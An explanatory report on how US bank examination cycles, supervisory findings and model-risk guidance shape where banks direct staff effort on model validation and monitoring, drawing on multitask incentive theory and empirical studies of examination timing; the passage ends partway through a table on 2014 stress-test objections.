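# How bank examination cycles shape which AI risks firms attend to

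## How a bank examination works and why it could steer effort

In a bank examination, a government supervisor inspects a bank. Examiners read the bank's records, interview its staff and test samples of its work, then send its board of directors a written report, usually with a rating. Three federal agencies examine banks in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that are its members. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises other insured state banks and runs the fund that repays depositors when a bank fails. The examination cycle is the interval between one examination of a bank and the next.

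Banks also depend on models, which are quantitative methods that turn input data into estimates, such as credit scores or loss forecasts. AI systems that produce such estimates are models too. Model risk is the chance of loss or harm because a model is wrong or because people misuse it. A bank has a limited number of staff to manage that risk, and examiners see only part of their work. Examinations might therefore lead staff to do more work on the files examiners request, to do more of it in the months before examiners arrive, and to pay less attention to risks that leave no written record. Bankers, supervisors and economists disagree about how strong this effect is and whether it does harm.

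### From planning to the closed finding

A hypothetical national bank has $4 billion in assets, is in good condition and uses a model to score car-loan applicants. Planning for its examination begins well before anyone visits. Under the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process*, the responsible examiner writes a supervisory strategy covering three examination cycles, with objectives, planned activities and the staff days each activity will need. The examiner draws on the bank's past ratings, its supervisory history and the agency's priorities for the year, and should discuss the strategy with the bank's managers while writing it. The car-loan team can therefore learn well in advance that examiners plan to review consumer credit.

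Examiners then send a letter requesting documents. Banks have long been able to guess much of what it will contain, because an older edition of the OCC's *Community Bank Supervision* handbook included a standard request letter as an appendix. Federal law gives examiners prompt and unrestricted access to a bank's officers, employees and records of any type, so they can go far beyond the letter, and the records they don't read are usually ones they didn't request.

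At an entrance meeting, the examiner-in-charge explains the scope of the work and confirms which staff will be available. During fieldwork, the examiners complete a "core assessment", the minimum set of conclusions they need before they can assign ratings. They add deeper procedures for specialized products or where they doubt the bank's controls. At the invented bank, an examiner notices that the last independent check of the scoring model was done before a large change in who applies for loans. The examiner tells the team at once, since OCC practice is to discuss preliminary conclusions as the work proceeds. At the exit meeting, the examiner-in-charge goes through the deficiencies, seeks commitments to fix them, gives preliminary ratings and, where possible, outlines what the agency plans to look at next.

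The board then receives the report. Its ratings follow the CAMELS system, named for its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each component, and the composite, is rated from 1 (least concern) to 5 (most), according to the OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2018). Models have no component of their own, so examiners have to reflect a weak scoring model in the rating for a component such as management or asset quality.

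The report creates work for the bank through its findings, which are deficiencies the supervisor tells the bank to fix. A finding is usually a "matter requiring attention" (MRA). The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* also describes a more urgent kind, the "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA), for significant deficiencies that a bank must correct as a priority. Examiners can raise smaller shortcomings as supervisory observations, which the bank is not required to act on.

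Suppose car loans are so large a part of the invented bank's business that bad scores could materially damage its finances. The stale check can then qualify as an MRA under the OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), an internal policy from an overhaul that narrowed what examiners may write up. The examiner must confine the MRA to one concern and set it out under five headings:

- the concern: the bank relies on scores that nobody independent has checked against its current applicants;
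- the cause, perhaps that no one had the job of ordering a new check when the applicant pool changed;
- the consequence, in this case loan losses that the bank did not price for;
- the corrective action, stated as a result to reach and not as a detailed method;
- the commitment, with deadlines and the names of the people responsible.

Managers who cannot settle on a remedy during the examination have 30 days from receiving the letter to commit to one. Examiners then normally assess progress every quarter. Once the bank has made the fix, they confirm that it works. If the bank's internal audit department has a satisfactory rating and has already checked the fix, examiners rely substantially on its work. Once they have confirmed the fix, they must close the finding and may not hold it open to see whether the improvement lasts. A bank that misses its deadline risks an enforcement action, and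 a problem that returns within three years of closure counts as a repeat. If the car-loan business had been trivial, the examiner could have written a supervisory observation at most, and could not have demanded a plan or tracked the bank's response.

The OCC openly wants this process to influence where banks put their people. It writes in the same policy that examiners who put material financial risks first encourage managers and boards to focus their resources there too. That statement shows the OCC's intent but doesn't establish the size of the effect.

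### How often examiners come

Federal law requires a full-scope, on-site examination of each insured bank every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Congress has raised the size limit for the longer interval several times. Regulators raised it from $500 million to $1 billion (ABA Banking Journal, *Agencies Finalize Extended Exam Cycle for Small Banks*, 2016), and it later rose to $3 billion (ABA Banking Journal, 2018). It is now $6 billion under an interim rule of September 10, 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks*, 2026).

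To qualify for the longer interval under the OCC's criteria, a bank within the size limit must also be well capitalized, hold a rating of 1 or 2 both for management and overall, be under no formal enforcement orders, and not have changed hands in the past year. Representative Maxine Waters, arguing for the higher limit in the debate reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), presented the longer interval as an incentive for community banks to manage themselves well. She also said the $3 billion limit had covered roughly 94 percent of banks when Congress set it, so the short cycle was already the exception.

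For the invented bank, the 2026 change reduces the number of full examinations over nine years from nine to six. Between examinations, supervisors still monitor banks remotely, and they may visit early if a bank's condition worsens. The OCC's handbook sets longer cycles of 24, 36 or 48 months for companies that provide services to banks, which can include their software suppliers, with at least one interim review between examinations.

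By contrast, OCC examiners work full time at the largest and most complex banks, and the agency meets the legal requirement through many smaller pieces of work over the cycle. Some of these are target examinations of a single product, function or risk, such as credit cards or internal audit, and each generally ends in its own supervisory letter. The resident team also updates its view of the bank's risks every quarter. The Federal Reserve likewise examines its largest firms several times a year, and it runs horizontal reviews, in which examiners study the same subject at several banks to compare them.

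The largest banks accordingly have more open findings per firm. At the end of 2025, the Federal Reserve had 121 open findings at the eight largest US banking groups, about 15 for each. It had 1,007 at the 3,316 organizations with under $10 billion in assets, or fewer than one for every three firms. A model-risk manager at a giant bank is nearly always answering to an examiner, while a manager at a small bank may go a year and a half between visits and have no open findings.

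### Models, validation and the paper they leave

In validation, people who did not build a model check that it is sound and works for its purpose. For the car-loan score, a validator would typically begin by checking whether the inputs plausibly relate to repayment and whether the people in the data used to build the model resemble current applicants. The validator would then compare the defaults the model forecast with those that occurred, and might build a rival model to see whether it does better. Finally, the validator would check whether the score suits the bank's use of it, because a score designed to rank applicants can do that well and still be a poor guide to how much money the bank will lose.

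Each stage can leave a record that an examiner can request and read. The builders write up the model's design, data and known limits. The validator writes a report that lists faults and dates for fixing them, and a committee may record its approval in the minutes. The bank also keeps a model inventory, which lists its models with their owners, uses and validation status. The inventory is an obvious place for an examiner to start, since one page can show which validations are overdue.

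Work on a model in daily use produces fewer written records. An analyst who notices that scores for one group of applicants have drifted, and calls the data team, may prevent a large loss without writing anything down. Many banks record such monitoring, but keeping the log takes time away from the monitoring itself, and a long log doesn't prove that anyone was paying attention.

The rules also don't always fix when a bank must validate its models. Orrick (2025), a law firm, notes that the OCC's guidance on model risk does not require annual validation. If a bank has set no firm date of its own, the examiners' arrival may be its strictest deadline.

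### Why measured work can crowd out unmeasured work

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) described the general form of this worry in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Incentive pay makes people work harder, but it also affects how they divide their attention among their duties. The paper's opening example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics warn that teachers paid this way will drill the basic skills the test covers and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

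In the simplest version, someone who wants work done (the principal) relies on someone who does it (the agent). The agent chooses how much effort to give to two tasks, t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost C. The principal gains B from the two together but can measure only the first task, and that imperfectly. The principal therefore pays a fixed sum plus a reward α for each unit of measured performance. The agent works at the measured task until a little more effort would cost as much as it earns. The unmeasured task earns nothing extra, so the agent does only as much of it as comes willingly. (Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus.)

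Now the principal raises α. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, effort on the unmeasured one falls, because each hour spent there now has a better-paid alternative. A sensible principal allows for this, and the best reward works out as

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task grows more tiring, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one makes the other more tiring. The denominator includes the agent's dislike of risk, r, and the noise in the measurement, σ²; the higher either is, the weaker the best reward. The numerator is the value of the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured work that the reward drives out. If that loss is large enough, the best reward is zero or negative. In the extreme case where an hour of work is equally tiring on either task, any positive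 reward leads the agent to abandon the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if that task is also essential, the principal does best to pay a flat wage.

In banking, the supervisor corresponds to the principal and the bank to the agent. Preparing the validation file is the measured task, live monitoring is the unmeasured one, and the reward is a better rating, a longer examination cycle or no findings. The comparison is loose because supervisors don't pay wages and can turn an unmeasured task into a measured one by asking for different records.

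The effect also depends heavily on the sign of C₁₂. If it is negative, the tasks help each other, and rewarding one increases effort on both. That is quite plausible here, because a validator who has just examined a model in detail knows where it is likely to fail and can monitor it more easily. The public comments on the 2026 rule about findings, which the OCC and the FDIC summarized in the Federal Register (2026), split over a similar question. One supporter of narrower findings complained that bank employees spend more and more time complying with examiners' mandates, which implies that paperwork and risk management compete for the same hours. Some opponents replied that policies and procedures can be leading indicators of financial risk, so a fault in the paperwork is an early warning. The agencies sided with the supporters, saying that the opponents had not demonstrated the link and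 that it did not match the agencies' own supervisory experience, which outsiders cannot easily check.

### An example with a hundred hours

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's model team has 100 hours to divide between a validation file, which examiners read, and live monitoring, which they do not. Each task prevents losses equal to $10,000 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so each additional hour prevents less than the one before. Examiners add a reward for the file alone, because a good file spares the bank the cost of a finding. That reward also grows with the square root of the hours spent on the file, and the bank chooses the split that gives the largest total of prevented losses and reward.

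| Reward for the file, per square root of hours | Hours on the file | Hours on monitoring | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | $141,000 |
| $10,000 | 80 | 20 | $134,000 |
| $20,000 | 90 | 10 | $126,000 |

With no examiners, the team splits its time evenly. If examiners add a reward equal to the file's own value, the file becomes worth twice as much to the bank. Under the square-root rule, the team then spends four times as many hours on the file as on monitoring, a split of 80 percent to 20 percent. Monitoring drops by 60 percent, but the losses prevented drop by only 5 percent, because the extra hours on the file do some good and the monitoring hours cut were the least productive. A visible shift toward paperwork can therefore do little damage. The damage grows as the reward rises, and it would grow faster if monitoring caught problems that no file could.

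The table also assumes a fixed 100 hours for the team, and examinations may well change that total. If the board fears a finding and pays for 120 hours, still split four to one, the team spends 96 hours on the file and 24 on monitoring and prevents about $147,000 of losses. That is more than the $141,000 prevented at the bank with no examiners, although monitoring gets less than half the time it gets there. A lopsided split is therefore not enough to show that examinations harm risk management.

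### Three predictions

If examinations steer effort, work on models should rise before an examination and fall afterward, provided that examiners judge the file as it stands on a given date and the bank can catch up on a neglected file late. The multitask argument alone does not predict these peaks, because in the continuous-time version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the agent works at an even pace throughout. Both conditions seem plausible for a small bank on a fixed cycle. At a bank with resident examiners, the peaks should be lower and cluster around target examinations of particular subjects. The new size limit offers a test, since well-run banks with between $3 billion and $6 billion in assets are moving from a 12-month to an 18-month cycle, and any rhythm in their work should lengthen to match.

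Effort should also follow past findings. An MRA attaches a deadline, a named person and a quarterly check to one piece of work, which makes that work more rewarding than similar work. This pattern alone would be weak evidence of steering, because a bank that learns of a real gap in its controls ought to fix it. Stronger evidence would be neglect of similar models that drew no finding, or a decline in the repaired model after examiners close the file.

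The remaining prediction is that risks which leave no record that examiners can review get less than their share of attention. In the example, that share is the 50 hours the bank would choose if it counted only its losses, but no one observes that number at a real bank. Researchers would have to work backward from failures and check whether the costly ones come disproportionately from areas of the bank where examiners had nothing to read. They would have the same thin records that the examiners had.

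### Banks bear their own losses

One objection applies to all three predictions. A bank loses money when a model fails, whether or not an examiner has looked at the model, so the bank's owners have strong reason to manage unexamined risks. On this view, the hours spent on a risk should depend mainly on expected losses and little on the examination schedule.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper supports the objection. In one variant, the unmeasured task is the upkeep of a valuable asset, and the result depends on who owns it. An employee with a strong bonus for output will neglect the upkeep, but an owner won't, because the owner bears any loss in the asset's value. An owner can even take too much care and produce too little. The paper gives the example of fast-food chains, where a franchisee keeps at least 90 percent of each extra dollar of sales while the manager of a company-owned store typically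 gets no explicit incentive pay. A bank resembles the franchisee. The OCC and the FDIC use similar reasoning when they defend leaving boards free to act on their own business judgment and tolerance for risk.

The worked example already accounts for part of this objection, since the bank there counts its losses in full and so never stops monitoring altogether. The objection is strongest for failures that are frequent and show up quickly, such as a fraud model that starts missing stolen cards and raises losses within the month. It is weaker for rare, very large failures, because shareholders can lose no more than their stake and the deposit insurance fund absorbs some of the rest. Also, the people who divide up the hundred hours are mostly employees, more like the manager of the company-owned store than the franchisee. Their superiors can easily see that a validation is overdue but may not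 learn for years which models someone was watching closely.

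## What studies of examination timing found

Economists have rarely been able to observe how bank staff divide their time, so almost all the evidence on examinations concerns things that are easier to count, such as the ratings examiners give, the losses banks report, the loans they make and whether they fail. This evidence can show that examinations change a bank's behavior, and sometimes when, but it is much weaker on whether anyone at the bank paid more attention to a model.

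The effect of examination frequency on banks' behavior is hard to measure because supervisors examine banks more often when they are worried about them. A simple comparison would find heavier losses at frequently examined banks and could make the examinations look like the cause. The more convincing studies use cases where the schedule depended on something other than the bank's health, such as a legally required rotation between agencies, a size threshold or, in one unusual case, a supervisor's office moving to another city.

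### How fast a rating goes stale

In the late 1980s many American banks went several years without an on-site examination. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, used that period to measure how long a rating stays useful. They studied 9,880 banks that had a rating on file at the end of 1987. Of these, 244 failed between April 1988 and March 1990. They ranked the banks from worst to best by rating and counted how many of the failures fell in the worst tenth. Then they repeated the count with a statistical model that estimated each bank's chance of failure from seven ratios in its call report, the accounts that every bank files each quarter.

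| Ratings included | Failures in the worst tenth, by rating | Failures in the worst tenth, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to one quarter old | 89% | 87% |
| Up to two quarters old | 88% | 87% |
| Up to three quarters old | 78% | 85% |
| Up to four quarters old | 73% | 86% |
| All | 74% | 88% |

Fresh ratings predicted failures slightly better than the model did, but the model did better once the sample included ratings three quarters old. Among the 2,008 banks whose ratings were based on figures from 1986 or earlier, the tenth with the worst ratings included only 59 percent of the failures, while the tenth the model ranked worst included 95 percent. Cole and Gunther's later article, *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), likewise reports that ratings become noticeably less accurate by the second or third quarter after they are assigned.

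The comparison is a little unfair to examiners. Regulators did not design the rating to predict failure, and Cole and Gunther had to use a makeshift average of the component ratings to rank banks within each of the five grades. The model also owed some of its success to examinations, because examiners make banks recognize losses and the corrected figures go into the call report that the model uses. Cole and Gunther therefore recommend such models as a complement to examinations, not a replacement.

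Hirtle and Lopez, in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Economic Policy Review* (1999), found that ratings stay useful for longer, largely because they asked a different question. They tested whether an old rating adds any information to up-to-date accounts, even if the accounts are the better guide. Using nearly 50,000 full examinations from 1989 to 1995, they built two models to forecast a bank's next rating, one based mainly on its accounts and the other adding its previous rating. For 1990, adding the previous rating raised the share of correct forecasts from about 67 percent to 75 percent when that rating was no more than six quarters old. When it was older, both models got about 40 percent right. Over the whole period, old ratings stopped helping after six to twelve quarters, and after only three to six at banks already in trouble.

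These figures would be misleading if supervisors had timed their visits to coincide with changes at the bank, but two separate checks found little sign of that. A harder problem is that the benchmark is another examiner's opinion. An examiner who reads the last report and defers to it will make the old rating look more informative than it was. The two studies are still compatible, because a year-old rating can be a worse guide than fresh accounts and yet add information to them.

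Neither study observed what bank staff do between visits. They bear only indirectly on the prediction that banks neglect risks without records, by showing how long supervisors may be relying on outdated information. An 18-month cycle, for which only banks in good condition qualify, is six quarters, the short end of Hirtle and Lopez's range. Supervisors can partly make up for the gap with the call report when the danger is bad loans, but they have much less information when it is a bad model. The ratios in Cole and Gunther's model cover capital, asset quality, earnings and liquidity, and a bank could let all its model validations lapse without changing any of these ratios until the losses arrived.

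### Losses that surface after examiners arrive

*Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams* (Gunther and Moore, 2002) compared 25,514 year-end call reports for 1996 to 1998, as banks first filed them, with the same reports as they stood in May 2000. Among banks examined in the first quarter after the report date, 6.3 percent had lowered the capital figure they originally reported. The share fell steadily for banks examined later, to 2.8 percent for those with no examination that year. The share that raised the figure stayed between 2 and 3 percent regardless of when the examination took place. Among banks that received a worse rating in a first-quarter examination, 18.2 percent lowered their reported capital.

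Weak banks might both revise their accounts more often and attract more examiners, so these differences don't prove that the visits caused the revisions. Gunther and Moore therefore estimated the effect of examinations using the number of quarters left in each bank's examination cycle, which strongly affects when examiners come but should not otherwise affect whether a bank restates last year's accounts. They estimated that an examination in the first half of the year raised the chance that a bank would increase its reported provisions (the money it charges against profit for expected loan losses) by roughly 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. That is a large effect, because only 1.3 percent of all the reports had such a revision.

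The revisions were also large relative to bank earnings. Among banks that revised their figures after a visit in the first half of the year, provisions rose on average by more than 0.6 percent of assets and profits fell by more than 0.5 percent of assets, when a typical bank earned about 1.2 percent of assets. The effect also appeared at banks rated 1 or 2, the two best ratings, so examiners were not just confirming problems they already knew about.

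This is good evidence that examinations change what banks report. It is also mild evidence against the prediction that work peaks before a visit, because banks that had put their books fully in order beforehand would have left examiners little to correct. Gunther and Moore also checked whether visits after a long gap led to more revisions, as one would expect if neglect built up between examinations, and found no convincing evidence that they did. But their method assumes that banks don't tidy their accounts as a visit approaches. If some do, their original figures would already have been more accurate, and the study would understate the effect of examinations.

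The figures also omit many corrections, because banks put them straight into their next report and never revise the old one. They cover 1996 to 1998, a calm period when banks had few losses to hide.

Evidence from Brazil more closely fits the prediction that banks focus their effort on what examiners find. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik studied actions that the country's central bank took after its supervisory software flagged problems in banks' data. The banks responded by revealing inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported. They also tightened lending to less creditworthy firms, which suggests that they changed more than their reporting. But the study is about loan reporting, so it doesn't show whether a bank that corrects a flagged loan also checks the model that scored it.

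### Preparing for the stricter examiner

US law created an unusually good test of whether banks prepare. State-chartered banks in good condition generally alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed rotation of 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) followed such banks from 1996 to 2010 and compared each bank under state supervision with the same bank under federal supervision. Because the rotation was fixed, federal examiners were not especially likely to arrive when a bank was doing badly.

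Federal examiners were still much stricter. They gave 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of those that took a bank to a rating of 3 or worse, while state examiners gave slightly more than half of the upgrades. The average rating zigzagged over successive examinations, worsening at federal ones and partly recovering at state ones. The gap was widest for the management component, where examiners have the most discretion. Examiners often have to record weaknesses in models under that component, so whether a poor validation lowers a bank's rating may depend partly on whether federal or state examiners review it.

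Banks reported more capital, more bad loans and lower profits under federal examiners, but their loan growth didn't change. The shifts were modest. Each extra quarter under a federal examiner moved the reported figures by about 3 to 5 percent of their usual variation within a bank.

Some of these changes began before the federal examiners arrived. Agarwal and colleagues call this "window-dressing" and say it was limited because the time between examinations was short. It is the most direct evidence from banking that activity rises before a visit. The label may be harsh, since a bank that admits to bad loans a few months before a strict examiner would find them is doing what supervisors want, even if for the wrong reason.

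The study's main weakness is that it compares strict examinations with lenient ones and includes no unexamined banks. Federal and state supervisors also confer between visits, which blurs the contrast. The banks were small, with average assets in 1996 of $160 million for those in the Federal Reserve System and $95 million for the rest. A bank of that size may have had no model-risk staff to redirect.

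### Air pollution on the days nobody measures

Air pollution offers a sharper test of whether people respond to an inspection calendar. Under the Clean Air Act, many US monitoring stations take readings on a fixed six-day schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data that also cover the days between readings and found that the air around these stations was significantly worse on unmonitored days. A press summary that Slashdot reposted as *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon* (2021) puts the gap at 1.6 percent in data from 2001 to 2013. After officials retired a station, pollution on its old monitoring days rose to match the other days, so the schedule was very likely the cause.

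The suppression was strongest in high-pollution periods when a city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. A follow-up paper, *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021), looked for monitors that shut down at convenient moments. Among more than 1,300 monitors, it found clusters of suspicious behavior in 14 metropolitan areas, so this kind of gaming seems confined to a minority of places.

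The comparison between polluters and banks holds only in part. A plant can postpone polluting work by a day, but a bad loan stays on the books for years and a proper validation usually takes weeks. An air monitor captures a single day, while a bank examiner can ask for every monitoring log since the last visit and see which months have no entries. Pollution mostly harms other people, but a bank bears at least some of the losses from its own mistakes. These differences would make banks respond less to the calendar than polluters do, which fits the small effects in Agarwal and colleagues' data.

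Work that leaves no record is harder to examine. An examiner who asks an analyst how closely she watches a model learns about the week of the visit but little about the previous year, which is roughly the same limitation the air monitor has. Zou found that cities made the most effort when they were close to the limit. This suggests that preparation should be heaviest at banks on the edge between a rating of 2 and a 3, where one grade decides whether examiners return in 18 months or 12.

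### When examiners come less often

The most dramatic evidence on examination frequency comes from thrifts, savings institutions that specialize in real-estate lending. In the 1980s the office that supervised thrifts in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. All but 11 employees quit rather than move, and only two of those who stayed were field agents, according to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche for *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*. Hiring was slow, and in 1986 the head of the national thrift regulator sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks.

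The affected thrifts faced the same rules as before, but fewer examiners checked on them. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) reports that these thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital, which raised their odds of failure. Their failures also cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent thrifts. An earlier version of the paper (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) adds that the extra risk-taking stopped once outside examiners arrived, which makes it much harder to attribute the effect to something other than the change in supervision.

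Losing nearly all examiners, however, is a much larger change than adding six months between visits. Many thrifts in the 1980s also had little capital left to lose, and their owners could gamble with insured deposits. The episode is strong evidence that owners don't always manage risk well without supervision, but it applies best to owners with little of their own money at stake.

Rezende and Wu's *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2013) studies smaller differences in examination frequency at ordinary banks. It compares banks just above the size limit for the longer examination cycle with very similar banks just below it. The limit has moved over the years (it was $250 million in the late 1990s and $500 million from 2007), which lets the two economists separate its effect from anything else that changes with size, such as another rule that might apply at the same threshold.

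In one study, more frequent examinations reduced loan losses and raised return on equity, the profit a bank earns on its shareholders' money. This casts doubt on the argument that banks already have every reason to manage their own risks. Sun (2014), discussing the paper, argued that if extra examinations lower risk and raise profit together, the banks cannot have been making the best available trade-off between the two beforehand. Examiners may catch mistakes that managers miss, or managers may not have been acting in their shareholders' interest.

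Emmons (2012), commenting on an earlier draft, objected that the study covers only small US banks and offers no evidence about large ones. This limitation matters for model risk because the banks with the most models are the ones with resident examiners.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more of supervisors' time, with banks of similar size in other districts that have bigger neighbors. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results. They did not grow more slowly or earn less, which is evidence against the complaint that examiners distract banks from their business, at least if the distraction is large enough to reduce profits. The matching is the study's weak point, because being the biggest bank in a district may bring other advantages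 that the data don't capture.

Supervisors' time is also limited. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) used the work hours of Federal Reserve supervisors to estimate how they weigh one bank against another. After 2008, the Federal Reserve moved supervisors' hours toward large banks. By the paper's estimate, this raised average risk across all banks because smaller ones lost supervision. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how supervisors choose.

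### From risk to attention

These studies provide fairly strong evidence that examinations affect risk-taking and reporting, but they don't settle whether examinations affect what staff inside the bank pay attention to. A bank can cut back on risky loans after an examination without spending more time on its models. It can also move ten people from live monitoring to validation files and show no change in its loan losses for years. Banks with more examinations could therefore have better results even if their staff time is split lopsidedly, as in the invented example of the team that grew from 100 hours to 120.

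*The Value of Regulators as Monitors* comes closest to providing evidence on a bank's own control work. It examines an unexpected cut in the Federal Reserve's off-site surveillance. Banks that lost surveillance managed their reported earnings more, which made their reporting less reliable, but they also appear to have spent more on internal audits. The extra audits support the view that owners will monitor a bank when the government monitors it less. Still, the stock market value of these banks fell by 7 percent relative to the book value of their equity, so the owners were not better off.

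That result suggests that banks may do less of some control work when examiners are already doing it, which complicates the idea that staff do whatever examiners look at and drop the rest. It is only a partial guide to model risk, because the cut affected remote surveillance rather than examinations, and an internal audit covers much more than models.

Granja and Leuz's *The Death of a Regulator* examines what happened when the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency with a reputation for leniency, and its banks passed to stricter supervisors. The banks then increased their small-business lending by about 10 percent on average. Most of the increase came from banks with plenty of capital, and especially from those that changed their management practices after the switch. Strict supervision thus seems to work partly by changing how managers run the bank, which is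 related to what they attend to. The study doesn't show which tasks got more or less of the managers' time.

The 2018 extension of the 18-month cycle to banks with up to $3 billion in assets could have provided more evidence on the effects of examination timing. About 430 more banks could qualify, according to an official estimate in regreport.info's *More than 400 more banks could be eligible for 18-month exam cycles* (2018). ABA Banking Journal reported at the time that the agencies said the change should not appreciably increase the banks' risk of deterioration or failure, but no published study seems to have tested that. Any before-and-after comparison would be difficult because the pandemic began little more than a year after the rule took effect and disrupted both loan losses and examinations. Recent research has also focused on other questions. *Supervising failing banks* (2026), for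 instance, concentrates on whether supervisors foresee failures and how stricter supervision affects banks already in distress.

Researchers could test how examination timing affects banks' attention without data on failures. Validation reports are dated, so researchers with access to them could check whether the time between validations grew at the banks that switched cycles but not at similar banks that didn't. Where banks keep logs of live monitoring, researchers could also check whether monitoring declined as an examination approached.

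## The US model-risk guidance of 2011 and its replacement in 2026

How long a bank waits between validations depends partly on what supervisors have told it to do. From 2011 to 2026, the main US text was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2011-12 at the OCC). The FDIC adopted it in 2017. The 21-page document was guidance rather than regulation, but some banks came to treat it as a set of rules, and some small banks validated their models more often than it required. In April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with shorter, looser guidance.

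### What the agencies asked for in 2011

Earlier guidance had concentrated on validation. The 2011 text covered the whole management of models, from design to daily use.

The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. The agencies wrote that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator lacks the right incentives if their bonus rises with the volume of car loans, competence if they can't follow the statistics, and influence if the lending department can ignore their warnings. An examiner can check reporting lines on an organization chart, but influence is harder to see. The agencies suggested looking for a pattern of model changes that resulted from validation.

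Validation had three parts: assessing the model's design, monitoring the model in use and comparing its estimates with actual results. The comparison is often a back-test, which uses results from a period that the developers didn't use to build the model.

Ongoing monitoring is the work most likely to leave no record, so the agencies asked banks to analyze overrides, the cases in which a person ignores or reverses a model's output. If loan officers at the invented car-loan bank reverse one score in five, the bank should find out why and track how those loans perform. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently do better than the score, often means that the model needs rebuilding. An override log also lets examiners see the problems loan officers have found in a failing model.

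The agencies also recognized that people dislike writing documentation. It "takes time and effort," they wrote, and developers who know a model well may not appreciate its value. They told banks to provide incentives for it and suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their validations. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about measured and unmeasured work applies inside the bank too. A developer with a bonus for thorough documentation may spend less time on problems that are hard to document. The agencies didn't discuss what work these incentives would displace.

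The agencies specified a frequency for only a few of these expectations. They said the board or its delegates should review the bank's model policies every year. Staff should review each model at least annually to decide whether it still works and whether the existing validation is enough, and this review could simply affirm the earlier work. The agencies called it "generally good practice" to repeat the full validation at "some fixed interval", but didn't say how long it should be. They let the frequency of monitoring depend on the model, the available data and the size of the risk.

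### How examiners used it

The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), said the accompanying text was for both banks and the supervisors assessing them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook booklet of more than 100 pages, gave the agency's examiners detailed procedures for using the guidance.

An examiner following the booklet at the invented bank would start with the working papers from earlier examinations, recent audit reports and the list of open issues. She would then obtain the bank's model policies, its board and committee minutes, and the reports managers use to supervise models. Next, she would ask what had changed since the last examination, including models, staff, data and markets. A change in who applies for car loans should come up here.

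The examiner looks closely at the model inventory. The 2011 guidance suggested 11 kinds of entry for each model, and the booklet lists 23, including restrictions on the model's use, other models that feed it and how long the bank expects it to remain valid. The examiner then reads a sample of validation reports, and checks the board's minutes for signs that directors understood the risks, discussed the important issues and challenged what managers told them.

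The booklet ends with a long questionnaire for examiners. Each question has spaces for a yes or no answer and for the documents that support it. One question is whether management's reports include a measure of models with past-due validations, and a "no" may indicate higher risk.

The fixed interval was firmer in these procedures than in the guidance. In 2011 the agencies had called full validation at a fixed interval generally good practice. The OCC's list of points for examiners to consider included whether "models undergo the full validation process at fixed intervals". Elsewhere in the booklet, however, the OCC wrote that banks generally set the frequency according to risk, and it repeated this in the questionnaire. An examiner could have found support in the booklet for either approach.

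The procedures also left room for judgment, as the OCC told examiners that they would seldom need every step and could call in the agency's economists for difficult models. Examiners were to talk to developers, confirm that monitoring began as soon as a model went into use, and check what managers did about the problems that validators found. Extensive documentation that led to no changes should therefore have counted against a bank.

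Because the booklet was public, a bank could fill in the questionnaire before the examiners did. Doing so might amount to rehearsing for a test, but it would still do some good if the invented bank discovered that nobody was monitoring its car-loan score.

### Stress tests put dividends at stake

The largest banks faced a more direct penalty for weak models. In the annual Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review, each bank submitted a plan for dividends and share buybacks and had to show that it could carry it out through a severe recession. The bank estimated its own losses and revenue in the recession, and the Federal Reserve made separate estimates with its own models.

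A bank could fail on quantitative grounds, for example if its main capital ratio fell below 5 percent in the Federal Reserve's estimates. The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014) also lists several qualitative grounds for failure: a weak process for judging how much capital the bank needs, inadequate assumptions or analysis, unsafe or unlawful practices, and important unresolved supervisory issues. An unresolved finding from an ordinary examination could therefore affect how much a bank paid its shareholders.

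In 2014 the Federal Reserve objected to five of 30 capital plans, four of them on qualitative grounds. All four of those banks had passed the 5 percent capital test.

| Bank | Lowest capital ratio in the severe scenario | Weaknesses in its forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 6.5% | Revenue and losses in important parts of its global business; scenarios that did not adequately cover its full range of activities |
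| HSBC North America | 6.6% | Revenue and losses in important parts of its business |
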